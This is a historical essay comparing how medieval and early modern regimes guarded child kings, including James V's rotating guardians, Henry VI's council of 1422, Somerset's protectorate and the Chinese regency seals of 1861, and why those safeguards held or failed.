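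The regency should have lasted until the king came of age, but it ended after about seven weeks. According to *L'Histoire de France racontée par les Contemporains*, the king's uncles Anjou, Berry and Burgundy then governed him. Anjou left in 1382 to claim the kingdom of Naples, and Burgundy became the leading man in the government. Nobody kidnapped the king, but the separation of custody from regency still failed because the dukes who were supposed to check each other found it easier to share power, and one of the guardians ended up governing.

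### The rotation of James V

James V inherited the Scottish throne in September 1513, at seventeen months. His mother, Margaret Tudor, was regent until she married Archibald Douglas, earl of Angus, in August 1514. The council removed her within weeks and sent to France for John Stewart, duke of Albany, the boy's nearest male relative and next in line to the throne.

Albany looked like the guardian Fortescue had warned about. At the parliament of July 1515, according to an English letter in British History Online's *Henry VIII*, the earl of Arran carried a sword before Albany, while Angus and another earl set a coronet on his head. Albany then took Stirling Castle, where Margaret had the king. According to Random Scottish History's *James V (1513-1542), King of Scotland* (2018), he gave the boy to four noblemen whom people regarded as the best patriots of the time, rather than keeping him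 himself. James was safe with keepers like these for nine years, although Albany spent much of that time in France.

Albany left for the last time in May 1524. In July Margaret and Arran brought James, now twelve, from Stirling to Edinburgh and proclaimed that he would rule in person, though in practice Margaret would. They locked up two bishops who refused to renounce Albany. In November Angus raided Edinburgh but failed to seize the king.

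He did better in parliament. In February 1525 he and his allies persuaded it to take James away from his mother and entrust the government to a council. Custody would pass from lord to lord, and Tudor Times' *James V* describes four guardians who were to change every quarter. The sources disagree about who went first. According to the essay on Dunbar, the act left James with the archbishop of Glasgow until November 1525. A chronicle of the period gives the first turn to Angus, who "wald on na wayis" (would by no means) part with the boy afterwards. Both could be true if the earl and the archbishop shared a turn. In Tudor Times' account, however, the rotation continued until June 1526 and the crisis came during Angus's turn.

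Angus had custody of the king that June and did not intend to give him up. James had turned fourteen in April, and on 14 June parliament declared that he now held the whole royal power and that all authority exercised on his behalf had ended. This legally abolished the rotation of guardians, since a king of age had none. It also let James cancel grants made in his minority. In practice, it gave control of the government to Angus, who still held the king.

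On 26 June James signed a bond with the earl of Lennox, promising to take Lennox's advice before anyone else's and to do nothing without it. In late July Lennox's ally Scott of Branxholme tried to free the king by ambushing Angus's party near Melrose, but lost. Lennox then accused Angus before the council of holding James captive. Arran replied that he stayed with the king at the king's own command, and that if James really were a captive no baron would be keener to free him. James, meanwhile, complained in a letter to Henry VIII that Angus was keeping him in "thraldom" against his will.

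On 4 September Lennox tried again at Linlithgow, apparently with the larger army. Angus and Arran beat him, and he died there. During the fighting Angus's brother George told James that the Douglases would keep hold of him even if he were torn to pieces. Parliament later found that Angus and Arran had fought in defence of their prince. Angus gave offices to his relatives and made himself chancellor in 1527.

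James escaped in the last days of May 1528, when he was sixteen. He seems simply to have gone to Stirling Castle while the Douglases were off their guard. He had the castle gates shut against them and soon forbade them, on pain of treason, to come near him. In September parliament took their lands. In the popular version of the escape, he slipped out of Falkland Palace dressed as a stable hand, but royal charters place him in Edinburgh at the time.

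### What would have made the rotation work

RPS's *James V (1513-1542)*, from the records of the Scottish parliament, lists one act on the king's guardianship in November 1524, two on his person in February 1525 and another in June 1526. But parliament had no way to make a lord who had the king give him up.

The timetable made things worse because no guardian could count on a second turn. People often keep to a rota because they expect another turn, and a lord who hands over the boy in May may get him back the following February. But only about thirteen months separated the February parliament from the king's fourteenth birthday, which was enough for one quarterly turn for each of the four guardians, with about six weeks over. The first guardian would get nothing in return for handing the boy over, and whoever had him near the end could have him declared of age and keep him.

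A better arrangement would have kept the king in one place and rotated the lords. James could have lived in one castle under a captain who answered to parliament, with each lord coming to attend him for three months and then leaving. To keep the king, a lord would then have had to take the castle, whereas Angus only had to stay. Albany's arrangement was closer to this, although it too broke down within about ten weeks of his final departure.

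Parliament could also have made each lord give the next lord in line a son or a castle as security before taking his own turn. The method was familiar, and James's new government used it in 1528, when it ordered Angus to lodge his brother and his uncle in Edinburgh Castle as sureties. A lord who refused to hand over the king would then have risked losing the son or castle, without anyone having to attack the king's escort.

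Another possibility was an outside power that both sides feared, as the pope's legate had been in England in 1219. In Scotland, Henry VIII was the obvious candidate, but he was backing Angus.

### The deposition of Edward V

In 1483 custody of the heir roughly met Fortescue's standard. Edward IV had sent his elder son to live at Ludlow, near Wales, in the care of Anthony Woodville, Earl Rivers. Rivers was the boy's uncle on his mother's side and had no claim to the throne. The boy was twelve and still in Rivers's care when Edward IV died on 9 April.

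The council in London argued over how much power to give the late king's brother Richard, duke of Gloucester. The Woodvilles and their allies wanted to crown the new king quickly, on 4 May. The lords had treated Henry VI's protectorate as finished when they crowned him in 1429, at the age of seven. By that precedent, an early coronation would have ended any protectorate of Gloucester's almost as soon as it began.

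Rivers set out for London with the king and perhaps 2,000 men. On 29 April he left the boy at Stony Stratford and rode back to Northampton to meet Gloucester. They spent a friendly evening together, but the next morning Gloucester arrested Rivers and rode on to the king. There he arrested the boy's half-brother and chamberlain, told the boy that these men had been plotting, and sent the escort home. Dominic Mancini, an Italian who was in London that summer, reports that Edward defended them, without effect, because his father had chosen them and he had seen nothing bad in them.

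The queen fled to sanctuary at Westminster Abbey with her younger son, the nine-year-old duke of York. Gloucester brought Edward to London on 4 May, and the council made Gloucester protector and put off the coronation until June. Gloucester lodged Edward in the Tower, but he did not yet have York. As long as York was out of reach, getting rid of Edward would only have made York king, under the control of Gloucester's enemies. Thomas More, writing about thirty years later, gave the queen a speech, almost certainly invented, in which she rightly argues that the boys were safe only while they were kept apart.

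On 13 June Gloucester had Lord Hastings, the late king's closest friend, executed without trial. Three days later, while armed men surrounded the abbey, the archbishop of Canterbury persuaded the queen to give up York so that he could attend his brother's coronation. On 22 June a preacher told Londoners that Edward IV's marriage had been invalid and his children were illegitimate. Gloucester took the throne on 26 June, 57 days after he seized the king on the road. People saw the two boys less and less often until they stopped seeing them altogether.

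Angus and Gloucester used the same method with different aims. Angus was the king's stepfather and could not inherit, so he needed James alive, and James outlasted him. Gloucester could take Edward's place. Keeping an heir from having custody of a child king therefore gave the child some protection, but it did little to stop other guardians from ruling through him.

### Was possession essential?

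Massey's (2020) review of Ken Emond's *The Minority of James V* summarises the general rule Emond draws from that minority. A regent who wanted to last had to provide justice and be seen to do so, spread patronage widely enough to build support, and protect Scotland's interests between England and France without looking like anyone's agent. He also had to keep possession of the king, because the king was the source of any minority government's legitimacy.

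The events of 1524 support Emond on the last point. Albany was legally governor until parliament deposed him in November, but Margaret had been in charge since July, when she took James out of Stirling. In 1528 Angus had the chancellorship, his family's offices and an army, but he lost the government within weeks of losing James. In the doctoral thesis that became the book, Emond adds that the magnates wanted a governor who could act like an adult king, especially in dealings with other countries. That may help explain why so many of them put up with whoever had James.

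But a regent did not have to keep the king in his own custody. Albany governed while other men kept James, and Marshal governed while des Roches kept Henry III. They needed keepers who would not hand the child to a rival. This weaker version of Emond's claim fits most of the cases here. Custody alone was not enough, since des Roches and Margaret each had a king in their care but neither controlled the government for long.

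Massey points out that Angus stayed in power without meeting all of Emond's conditions. Angus relied on his relatives and never built a broad coalition, since he could govern without one while he held the king. When James escaped, Angus had little other support, and few lords had a reason to help him get the boy back. Emond rates Albany's first period in Scotland as the best government of the minority. Albany had less need to hold on to the boy because people brought their disputes to him anyway.

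Albany is also a difficult case for Fortescue, since he was the heir and did James no harm. Bedford was next in line to Henry VI from 1422 until his own death in 1435, and he did Henry no harm either. He spent most of those years fighting for his nephew's claim to France. An uncle owed his rank to the dynasty and would probably lose it if a rival family took the crown. He also had lands, followers and experience that a safe outsider usually lacked. Only a count of many reigns could establish whether uncles were more often a protection or a threat, but the Roman lawyers' argument clearly applies to some of them.

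Bedford and Albany could expect to remain great men when their kings grew up, but Gloucester could not be sure of that. Edward V would be old enough to rule in a few years, and he had grown up among the Woodvilles, whom Gloucester had reason to fear. After arresting Rivers, Gloucester had more to fear from Edward as an adult, so his own safety gave him a motive to make sure the boy never ruled.

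## Government by council instead of by one guardian

When Henry V of England died on 31 August 1422, two of his brothers could reasonably expect to govern for his infant son, Henry VI. John, duke of Bedford, was the elder and was fighting in France. Humphrey, duke of Gloucester, was in England and wanted to rule. The lords instead gave the government to a council, which ran the kingdom until Henry VI took over in November 1437, and they wrote down its rules in unusual detail.

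### The council of 1422

*The King's Council* (Baldwin, 1913) explains that the king's death cancelled every royal officer's commission and dissolved the old council, so Gloucester and a group of lords had to summon a parliament on their own authority. The lords drafted a commission for Gloucester to open and dissolve parliament with the council's assent. He objected to the mention of assent, but gave way after the lords replied that they neither could nor would leave it out when the new king was so young, and that it protected him as much as them.

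In December, when parliament settled the protectorship on the two brothers, the lords also chose the councillors. The roll lists seventeen: two dukes, five bishops and archbishops, five earls, and five lesser lords and knights. Baldwin counts twenty-one by adding Bedford and the three chief officers of state: the chancellor, the treasurer and the keeper of the privy seal. People at the time thought it wrong for any one party to control the council, and Baldwin thinks no council chosen before it was better balanced.

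The men on the list would serve only on the terms they set out in five articles. The council would fill the important offices, leaving the protector the posts in the royal forests and the smaller church livings. It would also control the crown's leases, its wardships and its right to arrange the marriages of under-age heirs. Only the lords of the council could learn how much money the king had. Someone would record each day which councillors attended. The remaining article set the number of councillors needed for a decision and required the protector's advice on anything ministers would normally have asked the king about.

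The next parliament, in 1423, named twenty-three councillors and added eight more articles. No councillor, including Gloucester, could now grant a favour on his own when the decision belonged to the council, or write to foreign governments against the council's policy, which the councillors called a great shame. Later rules required a member to leave the room while the others discussed his affairs, and banned him from taking a bribe to support a petition. From 1430 nobody could add or remove a councillor, or dismiss one of the great officers, without the council's consent.

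### How many votes a faction needed

Historians summarise the voting rule differently. An editor's note in the *Parliament Rolls of Henry VI* says that any action needed the agreement of at least four councillors, and that important matters needed a majority. Baldwin says that six, or at least four, had to be present, not counting the officers of state. The article seems to have required the whole council, or failing that more than half of it, to attend for important business. Baldwin also quotes an addition, which he does not date, under which the assent of six or four was enough only if they were "the more part of the members then present".

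Taken together, these texts suggest that the majority of all the councillors was a rule about attendance, and that a majority of those who attended took the decision. With seventeen councillors, a faction would then have needed these numbers:

| Business | Smallest lawful meeting | Votes needed at that meeting | Votes needed if all seventeen came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Important | 9 | 5 | 9 |

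Other readings change the figures a little. If four men had only to be present, three of them could pass a routine act. If an important act needed a majority of the whole council, it always took nine votes. If we count the twenty-three men named in 1423, an important act needed twelve men present and seven votes.

On the likeliest reading, five men out of seventeen could take a great decision when few councillors attended. Four allies could pass a routine act if no more than three others turned up, because the four would then be a majority. The other councillors could prevent this by attending. From 1424 the council paid its members, and a councillor on £200 a year lost £1 for each day he missed during the legal term. The deductions saved very little, because the exchequer often could not find out who had been there and had to take the councillors' word for it. But Baldwin finds that they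 attended more regularly than the members of any earlier council, partly because the protector's friends and opponents both wanted to know what he was doing in the council's name.

Getting council members to say what they thought was harder. A rule of 1424 told the clerk to record who had voted for and against each bill, but the lords disliked it and mostly ignored it, preferring to look unanimous. In 1428 Lord Tiptoft signed a bill while remarking that he consented unwillingly. Sir John Fortescue, the judge who wrote against letting heirs have custody of children, complained that lesser men on the council never dared to contradict the great lords. But on one occasion in 1429, only Lord Scrope supported Gloucester, and everyone else in the room opposed him. A rule of 1430 postponed any disputed question to the next day, when the majority would decide it.

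### What Gloucester asked for

Gloucester claimed the right to govern by birth and under the will of his brother, Henry V. In a codicil added on his deathbed, Henry had given Gloucester the chief *tutela* of his baby son, Henry VI. *Tutela* was a term from Roman law, in which a tutor managed a ward's affairs and accounted for them when the ward grew up. Since Henry VI was under nine months old, nobody could have called Gloucester to account for well over a decade.

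The lords looked for precedents from earlier minorities, consulted lawyers and decided that Gloucester had no case. They said a king could not give anyone the government beyond his own lifetime without the consent of the lords and commons. They made Gloucester chief of the council while Bedford was away, and later told him they had done this "to ease and appease you".

Gloucester was not satisfied for long. By January 1427 the councillors had heard that he meant to govern as he pleased once Bedford went back to France, and to answer only to the king, when the king came of age. While Bedford was still in England, they put their view to both brothers. They said that the king already had as much authority as he would ever have as an adult, but that the lords exercised it when they met in parliament or in a great council, and the named councillors exercised it at other times. Bedford accepted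 this, and then so did Gloucester, who was ill in bed.

In March 1428, with Bedford abroad, Gloucester tried again. He told the lords in parliament that he had heard differing opinions about his powers, asked them to settle the matter, and said he would stay out of the chamber until they did. He may have hoped that they would give him more power rather than do without him, but they answered that a protector had no authority to govern. They reminded him that he and Bedford had both agreed to the terms, said they were surprised that he now wanted different ones, and required him to be content with those he had.

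Every councillor stood to lose if Gloucester won, because the council controlled offices, wardships and marriages that a regent would have given to his own friends. The lords also had good reason to doubt him. Even Vickers (1907), who set out in *Humphrey, Duke of Gloucester* to clear him of some of what historians had blamed him for, thought he might have inherited a "restless and unstable character" from his mother's family.

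### Feuds, money and delay

The rules kept Gloucester from becoming regent but did not stop him from acting on his own. In 1423 he married Jacqueline, countess of Hainault, whose lands were wanted by the duke of Burgundy, England's most valuable ally against France. The article against private letters to foreign governments was probably aimed at Gloucester, but he went further and invaded Hainault in October 1424. The expedition failed, and Bedford had to give up territory in France to keep the alliance. Parliament did not forbid Gloucester to pursue the quarrel until afterwards, in 1425.

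While Gloucester was away, his uncle Henry Beaufort, bishop of Winchester, ran the government as chancellor. Beaufort was also the crown's greatest lender, and he and Gloucester loathed each other. In October 1425 Gloucester told the mayor of London to keep Beaufort out of the city, and the two men's followers fought the next day. The archbishop of Canterbury and a visiting Portuguese prince mediated to stop the fighting. Beaufort then wrote to Bedford, begging him to come home if he wanted to save the state. Kleineke (2026) observes in *The true beginning of troubles?* that the quarrel called the whole 1422 settlement into question after only three years.

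Bedford landed in December and stayed for fifteen months. Gloucester refused to go to a council meeting if Beaufort would be there, and the other councillors told him that even a king could not reasonably refuse to meet a peer. Early in 1426, the lords made peace between Gloucester and Beaufort at the Leicester parliament, though neither man was sincere. It became known as the Parliament of Bats because men carried clubs when they were not allowed swords. Beaufort gave up the chancellorship and soon became a cardinal. His new rank let Gloucester argue for years that Beaufort could no longer be bishop of Winchester or sit on the council.

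In 1432, while Beaufort was abroad, Gloucester's party removed three of Beaufort's allies from office: the treasurer, the king's chamberlain and the steward of the household. Baldwin names them among the council's hardest-working members. The chamberlain, Lord Cromwell, appealed to the lords in parliament, arguing that his dismissal broke the ordinances of 1430. The lords cleared his name, and he became treasurer the next year, but the other two got no such vindication. All three stayed on the council, however, and Gloucester never replaced its whole membership.

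The feud was of some use to the lords, since each man had every reason to find out what the other was doing and tell them. In Wolitzky's model, two advisers stay honest because they can be threatened with a decision that both would hate, but the lords had no such threat. Their best option was to send for Bedford, which took England's commander away from France.

Sharing power among twenty councillors also gave each of them a chance to profit from it, and some did. Baldwin found petitions for royal favours that the same man had presented as a suitor and endorsed as a councillor. Gloucester's salary as chief councillor rose from 2,000 marks to 5,000 in 1431 (a mark was two-thirds of a pound). By 1429 the government was spending £20,000 a year more than it received, mostly because of the war, and Baldwin thinks the council's generosity made matters worse. But when Bedford asked for castles and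 lands in Gascony that his heirs could inherit, the councillors answered that they dared not give away the king's inheritance, and he dropped the request.

Slowness was the drawback of council government that most struck Nicolas, who edited the council's papers in the 1830s as *Proceedings and Ordinances of the Privy Council of England*. In April 1430 Henry VI went to France to be crowned, taking some of the councillors with him. The two halves of the council agreed that neither would settle important business without the other. Early in October the councillors in England decided to hold a parliament in the new year, but they had to wait seven weeks, until 27 November, for approval from France before they could summon it. They also put off envoys who proposed an alliance with Aragon and a marriage for the king, and they would not conclude a truce with Scotland on their own. Nicolas thought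 nobody could have invented a worse system of government, and he blamed it for the rapid decline of the English cause in France.

Seven weeks was a real delay, but his verdict is too harsh. The arrangement was made in 1430 in response to the king's journey and was not part of the 1422 design. The decline had also begun before then. The French relieved Orléans in May 1429 and crowned Charles VII at Reims that July. In ordinary years the council could decide a disputed question in two days.

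### Giving the power back

The protectorship ended with Henry's coronation in November 1429, though Gloucester kept the title of chief councillor. The council governed for another eight years. By 1435 or 1436 the king was signing grants in a boyish hand, and the councillors, who thought him too generous, advised him to give each office to a man suited to it. On 12 November 1437, when he was nearly sixteen, he formally reappointed his council. Most of the old members stayed, but he reserved decisions on pardons, church livings, offices and other favours for himself, and the council could no longer settle important matters without him.

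The council did well at handing over power. After fifteen years with much the same members, it gave Henry, now grown, the powers it had held for him since he was a baby. He was free to use them as he chose, though he used them badly.

The lords returned to this arrangement when they had an adult king who could not rule. In August 1453 Henry, now thirty-one, lost his reason and stopped responding to anyone. Griffiths (1984), in *The King's Council and the first Protectorate of the Duke of York*, describes minutes of council meetings on 30 November and 5 December that year, so the councillors carried on for months with a helpless king and no protector. When the chancellor died in March 1454, a deputation asked the king for instructions about a successor, but he did not respond. The lords then chose Richard, duke of York, as protector. They gave him the title that parliament had given Bedford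 and Gloucester, and repeated almost word for word the 1428 sentence about what the title did not mean. York insisted on a record that he had taken the post at the lords' request.

Henry recovered around Christmas, and York was out of office within about two months, so the king regained his powers a second time, much faster than before. But the arrangement did not protect a protector after he stepped down. The king freed York's chief enemy, Edmund Beaufort, duke of Somerset, whom the lords had imprisoned, and restored him to favour. In May 1455 York and his allies attacked the royal party at St Albans, killed Beaufort and took control of the king. York became protector again that November. In 1454 he had served at the king's pleasure, but now only the king in parliament, with the lords' advice, could discharge him. Henry did so in parliament in February 1456. Gloucester had faced no comparable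 danger when his protectorate ended in 1429, because he remained the chief councillor and was the king's uncle.

### The council that gave itself away

Henry VIII had more legal authority than Henry V to plan for his son's minority, because Parliament had passed an act that let him name in his will the people who would govern for an under-age heir. The will, dated December 1546, named sixteen executors to serve as the boy's council until he was eighteen. They had equal rank as executors, and none could act alone. Every decision needed the written agreement of a majority of the whole number, which meant nine of the sixteen. This was formally a stricter rule than the one of 1422.

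Henry VIII died on 28 January 1547, when his son Edward VI was nine. Edward Seymour, the boy's maternal uncle, kept the death secret and went to fetch him. By 31 January he had brought the new king to the Tower of London, where the executors of Henry's will met. They decided that they needed a leader, partly so that foreign envoys would know whom to approach. Thirteen of the sixteen signed an agreement that made Seymour protector of the realm and governor of the king's person, but required him to get the others' advice and consent before doing anything.

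Sir William Paget, the late king's secretary, had made arrangements in advance. He later reminded Seymour of promises made in a gallery at Westminster while Henry was dying. Henry's will required the executors to complete any gifts he had promised, and in February Paget testified to what those gifts were. Seymour became duke of Somerset, and several other executors received titles and lands.

The most likely opponent was the chancellor, Thomas Wriothesley, who held the great seal. He became earl of Southampton in the February distribution, but early in March Somerset's party accused him of delegating his legal work without permission and took the seal from him. About a week later Somerset obtained letters patent in the king's name that let him choose councillors himself and consult as many or as few of them as he thought fit. In about six weeks, decisions that had required nine votes had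 come to require only his.

Somerset's brother Thomas got a barony and an admiralty out of the distribution but felt cheated. He looked up the minority of Henry VI and found that one man had been protector while others had charge of the king. He planned to ask parliament to divide the offices in the same way, and to become Edward VI's governor himself. The precedent was sound, but Thomas was reckless. He slipped Edward pocket money and plotted to win him over, and Somerset's government beheaded him in March 1549.

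After Somerset won the freedom to ignore advice, he received less of it. In May 1549 Paget warned him that he snapped at councillors who disagreed with him, and that they would stop telling him what they thought. That summer two large rebellions broke out while his war in Scotland drained the treasury. John Dudley, earl of Warwick, who had put down one of the rebellions, met other councillors in London in early October. Somerset called for men to defend the king and took Edward by night from Hampton Court to Windsor Castle.

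Somerset held the king, as Angus had in Scotland, but he had no army. Lord Russell and Sir William Herbert, who commanded the troops returning from the west, refused to help him. Most of the council had joined Warwick, and Somerset surrendered within days. Edward listed the charges against him in his journal, among them "following his own opinion, and doing all by his own authority". The councillors abolished the protectorate.

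This shows that the councillors could still take back the power they had given away, but only with soldiers nearby, and they soon came under Warwick's control. He never called himself protector. Early in 1550 he pushed Southampton and the earl of Arundel off the council, became its president, brought in his own supporters, and filled the king's private rooms with men he trusted. In 1551 he made himself duke of Northumberland. He had Somerset, who had returned to the council, arrested again and executed in January 1552. Orders went out in the council's name and its members signed them, but Northumberland chose those members, so he didn't need to change the voting rule.

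Northumberland also had to be present to control the council. In June 1553 he got the councillors to support the dying Edward VI's plan to leave the throne to Lady Jane Grey, who had just married Northumberland's son. They proclaimed her queen in July. But when Northumberland marched out of London to capture Edward's half-sister Mary, the councillors he had left behind proclaimed Mary queen.

### Why one council held and the other did not

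The two arrangements differed in several ways at once:

| Condition | 1422 | 1547 |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the rules | Lords and commons in parliament | Henry VIII by will, with parliament's permission |
| Head of the council | Bedford, or Gloucester in his absence, with powers stated in an act | Nobody, until the executors chose Somerset |
| Charge of the king | The duke of Exeter | Somerset |
| Choice of new councillors | The lords, then the council itself | Somerset, from March |
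| Strongest rival | Beaufort, with Bedford in reserve | Wriothesley, until March |
| Next parliament | October 1423 | November 1547, about eight months after Somerset's patent |

The wording of the rules explains little. On 31 January 1547 Somerset accepted a consent requirement at least as strict as Gloucester's. He was also Edward's maternal uncle, and so safe by Fortescue's standard, which may have protected Edward's life but not the council.

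Bedford is the most obvious rival explanation. He probably made it safer for the lords to refuse Gloucester, but they did not need him in England to do so. While Bedford lived, any power the lords gave Gloucester came partly at the expense of an elder brother with an army, and Gloucester could not easily punish them for refusing. Bedford's presence clearly mattered in 1426 and 1427, and his visits stopped the feud from becoming a war. Gloucester's raid on the great offices in 1432 came while Bedford was away, and Cromwell returned to office in the year Bedford came back. But Bedford was in France when the lords refused Gloucester in 1422 and again in 1428. Bedford's death in September 1435 left Gloucester next in line to the throne, and Gloucester still did not take over the government in the two years before Henry began to rule.

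Greed alone does not explain why the executors accepted Somerset, because greed also made the councillors of the 1420s refuse Gloucester. Those councillors controlled the crown's patronage together, so each of them would have lost something every year under a regent. In 1547 the executors could take a large share at once by following the man who was about to control the rest. The gifts could have influenced their choice even though they chose Somerset before they received the lands and titles, because Paget could have told them what to expect. But the gifts do not seem to have been enough by themselves, since Somerset still had to remove Wriothesley three weeks after he became an earl.

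Henry VIII made Somerset's task easier by removing the people who might have resisted Somerset. He executed the earl of Surrey nine days before his own death, left Surrey's father, the duke of Norfolk, in the Tower under sentence of death, and left Stephen Gardiner, the ablest conservative bishop, off his list of executors. None of the sixteen executors had Beaufort's money or Bedford's rank. Gloucester's military expedition to Hainault also made him easier to refuse, while Somerset in 1547 was a successful general who had not yet governed.

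Gloucester and Somerset also needed permission from different people. Gloucester had to ask the lords in parliament, many of whom were not on the council and had no reason to increase his power. *The Parliament Rolls of Medieval England, 1275-1504* (Curry, 2012) prints the records of seven parliaments from the first nine years of Henry VI's reign, and these parliaments also dealt with disputes between the king's advisers. Somerset needed only the signature of a nine-year-old king in his own custody and the agreement of colleagues who owed him their latest promotions. Parliament had dissolved at Henry VIII's death, and by the time a new one met, Somerset had held his wider powers for most of a year. The executors' rules required a majority to consent to every act, but did not prevent a majority from giving up that requirement in a single decision.

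## Seals, temporary grants and the right to revoke

In March 1547 Somerset's party took the great seal from Chancellor Wriothesley before they obtained Somerset's new patent. A chancellor who disliked the patent could have refused to seal it. Most people bound by a royal order never met the king and judged the order by its seal, so few outside the council would have had reason to obey an unsealed patent.

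*The Seeds of Modern Bureaucracy* (Kourris, 2024) describes how the chancery, the king's writing office, made decisions enforceable under Henry III. Clerks noted who had witnessed a grant, drafted it in Latin, checked the date and place, attached the right seal and sent it to the beneficiary. They also wrote to local officials, who read the grant out in court or put the new holder in possession. A sheriff who received such a letter could not easily find out whether the king had intended the grant. A guardian who controlled the seal could therefore give away a manor in a boy king's name without his knowledge. Requiring the child's signature protected him no better, because a guardian who lived with him could usually get him to sign.

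The chancery mostly used letters patent for temporary or lifetime grants. It used charters for permanent grants, which in theory the crown could not take back. A guardian could therefore do the most lasting harm with a charter, and in 1218 Henry III's guardians gave up the power to make permanent grants.

### The great seal of 1218

For the first two years of Henry III's reign, William Marshal used his own seal on royal letters, and the pope's legate occasionally used his. In December 1216 the legate and the bishop of Winchester sealed two letters that secured Marshal's rights in Ireland, evidently so that Marshal would not have to authenticate orders in his own favour.

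By the autumn of 1218 Marshal's health was failing and the legate was about to leave, so the government needed a seal that did not belong to either man. According to Norgate, a goldsmith called Walter of the Hithe was paid forty shillings to make one of silver. Early in November the guardians used it to seal letters warning that nobody could use the seal for a permanent grant until the king came of age, and that any such grant would be void. The legate, both archbishops, the justiciar and many bishops and lords witnessed the letters. Probably on the same occasion, the bishop of Winchester, the chancellor, the justiciar and the council swore to keep for Henry all the land his father had held when the civil war began.

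The rule against permanent grants applied to whoever held the seal, and it worked largely because it was public. A man who was offered a manor "for ever" in 1220 could know that the gift was void, so he had little reason to pay for it, and the government did not need to catch a corrupt guardian making such a grant.

The guardians could use the seal fairly freely, except to make permanent grants. Each letter named someone who attested it, or vouched for it as a witness. Marshal attested the letters at first, then Pandulph and des Roches did so together in April 1219, when Marshal was dying, and later de Burgh did so as justiciar. Archontology dates the king's control of his seal to 10 December 1223, after which he attested the letters himself. The Ames Foundation notes that the pope, Henry's overlord, had allowed this only under certain restrictions. The ban on permanent grants stayed in force.

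The guardians seem to have kept the rule well for gifts to individuals. Norgate finds them still making grants "until our coming of age" in August 1226. Llywelyn, the most powerful prince in Wales, had received the castles of Cardigan and Carmarthen on those terms in March 1218, even before the new seal existed. He had to maintain them from their own revenues and do justice there in the king's name. By 1226 Marshal's eldest son held the castles, and he surrendered them when the king asked.

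Other men gave up castles less easily. King John had put Robert de Gouy in charge of Newark, which belonged to the bishop of Lincoln, and Robert had sworn to return it to the bishop if John died. When the guardians ordered him to do so in June 1217, he ignored them and said the crown owed him money. He formally surrendered the castle that October but stayed in it. He left in July 1218, after Marshal had brought an army and sent for miners, and even then the bishop paid him £100 for the provisions inside. A time limit on a grant established who had the right to a castle, but the government still had to remove a holder who refused to leave, which at Newark took thirteen months.

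The guardians' largest departure from the rule against permanent grants was Magna Carta. The version of 11 February 1225, which Liberty Fund's *1215* prints, granted its liberties permanently when Henry was only seventeen. Read strictly, the letters of 1218 made it void, but Edward I confirmed it in 1297 and it became the first English statute. The king's subjects had bought it in 1225 with a tax of a fifteenth of their movable goods, which he needed to defend Gascony. A permanent grant of land to one lord would have given every other lord a reason to object. But most lords gained from Magna Carta, so few people had a reason to invoke the rule against it.

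### Paying for confirmation in 1227

The ban ended in January 1227, when Henry was nineteen. On 21 January he told the sheriffs that he would now issue charters. Anyone who held land or liberties by his ancestors' grant or his own order had to appear before the start of Lent and show by what right they held them. The chronicler Roger of Wendover understood this to mean that old charters were no longer valid unless people paid to renew them, at a price set by Hubert de Burgh.

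Carpenter (2006), in *Fines made with Henry III for the confirmation of charters, January–February 1227*, examined the rolls recording the payments and found a milder policy. King John had told his judges to disregard his ancestors' charters unless he had confirmed them. Henry did not say this, and Carpenter finds no sign that he disregarded unconfirmed charters in practice. Many important churchmen and monasteries never sought confirmation, so it looks largely voluntary.

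By late October 1227, those who did come had promised 3,975 marks (£2,650) and two riding horses. The money was between an eighth and a fifth of the crown's yearly revenue, which was perhaps £15,000 to £20,000. Many of the payers had permission to pay in instalments. Peter des Roches, bishop of Winchester and the king's former guardian, offered the most, 750 marks. The Templars offered 600, and some small religious houses only five or ten. The list includes thirty-three religious houses, two bishops and the two military orders, but only eight laymen and two towns.

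Most of these people wanted confirmation of charters issued before the minority, especially by John. They were therefore paying mainly for reassurance at the start of a king's full rule, and only a small part of the money can have come from making the guardians' temporary grants permanent.

Hubert de Burgh and his allies gained most from the end of the ban, since they could now receive permanent grants, and Carpenter finds them collecting these in 1227. Norgate doubts that this was Hubert's main reason for ending it, because Henry wanted to fight in France and had an empty treasury. Hubert may well have had both reasons. The rule of 1218 had kept the crown's land from him for eight years, but it had no end date, and when the council chose one, Hubert was chief adviser to the nineteen-year-old king.

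### Two seals in Beijing

When the Xianfeng emperor of China was dying in August 1861, he named eight ministers as regents for his five-year-old son, the future Tongzhi emperor. The regents would draft the edicts, but according to 5000yan's *Xinyou Coup*, no edict would take effect without two seals. One belonged to the emperor's widow, the empress dowager Ci'an. The other belonged to the boy, and his mother, the dowager Cixi, kept it for him.

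The regents could write orders but could not issue them without the dowagers, who could block orders but had no authority to write their own. This arrangement resembles the rule for two advisers in Wolitzky's lecture, except that the dowagers did not have to be impartial. They wanted to govern, and so did Prince Gong, the late emperor's brother, whom the emperor had left off the list of regents.

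The emperor had died at Rehe, north of Beijing, and custom required his son and widows to meet his coffin when it reached the capital. EBSCO's *Cixi's Coup* relates that Cixi used this custom to insist on travelling separately with Ci'an and the boy, while the regent Sushun followed with the coffin. Her party reached Beijing on 1 November, a day ahead of him, and wrote edicts with Prince Gong for the arrest of all eight regents. That night Prince Chun arrested Sushun in his camp outside the city. The edicts came out the next day, accusing the regents of subverting the state and mishandling foreign affairs.

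The seals let the dowagers issue edicts as well as refuse them, because officials recognised a genuine edict by its seals. Once the dowagers had a prince to help them write, they could produce a document that looked exactly as the late emperor had said it should. The regents could not, since both seals and the child were in Beijing. The dowagers still needed Prince Chun and his men to make the arrests, but they could present the coup as the emperor's act, while any resistance by Sushun would have looked like revolt.

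The boy gained nothing from the veto his father had attached to his seal. He was too young to use it, and his mother, Cixi, used it to take over the government. Before the coup, the eight ministers and the two dowagers needed each other's consent. Afterwards the dowagers governed together, listening to officials from behind a screen, with Prince Gong in high office, and nobody outside that group held a veto. Cixi might still have been a kinder guardian than Sushun, but if she was not, the boy was no better protected than before. She later governed in the name of another emperor, Guangxu, even after he had grown up.

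In England the ban on permanent grants applied to every holder of the seal, so the seal could pass from Marshal to Pandulph or de Burgh without giving either man the power to grant land permanently. The Chinese safeguard was the power of particular people to refuse, and it disappeared once those people were running the government.

### The Scottish right to take things back

Scottish kings mostly relied on undoing their guardians' decisions later. *The origin and organization of the covenanting movement* (MacInnes, 1987) explains that a rule for this developed because Scotland had so many royal minorities. Between the ages of twenty-one and twenty-five, a king could cancel all grants of royal land, pensions and offices that others had made for him before his majority.

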